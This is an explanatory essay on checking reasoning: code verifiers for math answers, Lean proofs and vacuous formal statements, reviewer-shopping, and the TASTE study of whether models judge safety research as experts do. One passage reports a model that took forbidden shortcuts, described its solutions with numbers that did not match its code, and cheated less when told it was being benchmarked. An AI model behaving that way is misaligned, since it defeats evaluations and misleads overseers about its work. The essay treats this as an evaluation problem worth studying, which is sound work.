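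The verifier is unreliable at writing the program, though the program itself is reliable. The verifier judged about 73% of one model's solutions correctly, but on problems the model gets wrong 80% of the time, a checker that rejected every solution would be right more often. The check helps if right solutions pass more often than wrong ones. Giving passing solutions extra votes allows for some mistakes and worked better than counting only those solutions. A very weak verifier made the votes less stable than they were with no check.

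The researchers also tried giving the tool to the model in training instead of the verifier. The model ran code while solving the problems, and the researchers took an ordinary vote on the results, but it did worse than with no tool. Because the verifier bases its program on the solution's reasoning, the program can expose an arithmetic error but may repeat a misreading of the question. If a solution treats a 20% discount as $20 off, a program that subtracts 20 will confirm the wrong answer.

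### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker is the strictest of these tools. In Lean, a widely used checker, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Lean will reject an argument that affirms the consequent, however sure its author is. Gödel's theorem means that Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so trust in it has to rest on other grounds, such as the small size of the kernel.

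AI systems now produce important proofs that Lean can check. OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. Mathematicians can use Lean to check the proof, so they don't need to trust the models' opinion of it.

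She still has to read the theorem, because Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistypes the condition as "above 2 and below 2". No number satisfies that condition, so Lean will accept a one-line proof. The statement is vacuously true, like the claim in the five-and-ten problem that the $10 note was worth nothing.

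In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle wrote a Lean proof of a statement that a public list had given as an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but an earlier paper that Erdős co-wrote contained a harder version of the question, which the proof didn't settle. Mathematicians noticed this by comparing the formal statement with the original papers. If the same model writes the statement and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect both, so someone else should read the statement.

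### When the reasoner controls the check

A good check can fail if the reasoner decides when to stop checking. Suppose each of five independent reviewers would catch a particular flaw 75% of the time. If one objection is enough to send the work back, the flaw gets past all five about 0.1% of the time. If the author can keep asking until one of them approves, it gets through 76% of the time. A programmer does the same thing by asking a model to review the same code in fresh sessions until one review is favourable.

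The reasoner may also explain the result away. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial collaboration in *Nature* that tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted, and the researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither theory's leading supporters gave it up. They may have been right, since a theory can survive one failed prediction, as Newton's theory of gravity did when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. But agreeing on the predictions in advance didn't settle how much a failed prediction should count against a theory.

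Someone with no stake in the result can still doubt a correct warning. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing an Anthropic model on tasks that tempt it to cheat. The automatic graders reported some cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice suspected bugs in the graders. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

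The same post gives an example of a check that changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. On one task, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative. They cover only one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most telling change from an earlier set of tests, and they don't show how the model came to behave this way.

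If the difference is real, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model behaves at other times. A restaurant's hygiene score is unreliable in the same way if it cleans its kitchen only when it expects an inspector. Inspectors usually deal with this by arriving unannounced. The equivalent for a model is a test it can't distinguish from ordinary work, and such tests become harder to design as models get better at recognizing them.

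### Judging research without an answer key

Some questions have no ground truth to look up, such as which of two research projects is more worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could make this kind of judgment about AI safety research. It used experienced researchers' preferences in place of right answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four to a question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether a preference was more than one person's opinion, Baig and colleagues compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

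| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

*How often the other pair shared a researcher's preference between two proposals written for the same question. Tossing a coin would give 50%.*

Experts agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict, and discussion alone didn't change that. Agreement was clearly better only when a researcher still felt strongly confident in a preference after the discussion, which was true of just 65 comparisons. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others had simple causes such as misreading a proposal.

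For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. They think this figure is slightly too low, because they often had to combine scores from two people who use the scale differently. But it could be a little too high, because they chose the pairs using filters that had raised agreement in the same data.

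The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of the pairs, and the worst matched it in about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers.

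Some of the error is unrelated to research judgment. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the other 74 pairs.

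A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal in total. The models wrote relatively little before answering and couldn't search the web. With more time, both might have given different answers.

The larger difficulty is that researchers can agree and still be wrong. If two researchers each picked the better proposal 87% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree 77% of the time. But they could also agree that often because they belong to the same small field and like the same fashionable topics. In that case, a model that matched them perfectly would have learned their shared errors, and one that disagreed with them might be right. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because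 it has no independent measure of which proposal was better.

Safety researchers could get closer to ground truth by carrying out some proposals they had rated poorly along with the ones they liked, just as an employer can learn from hiring a few applicants she would normally reject. They would still have to decide which results were valuable, and for research on the risks of future AI systems, that might not be clear for years.
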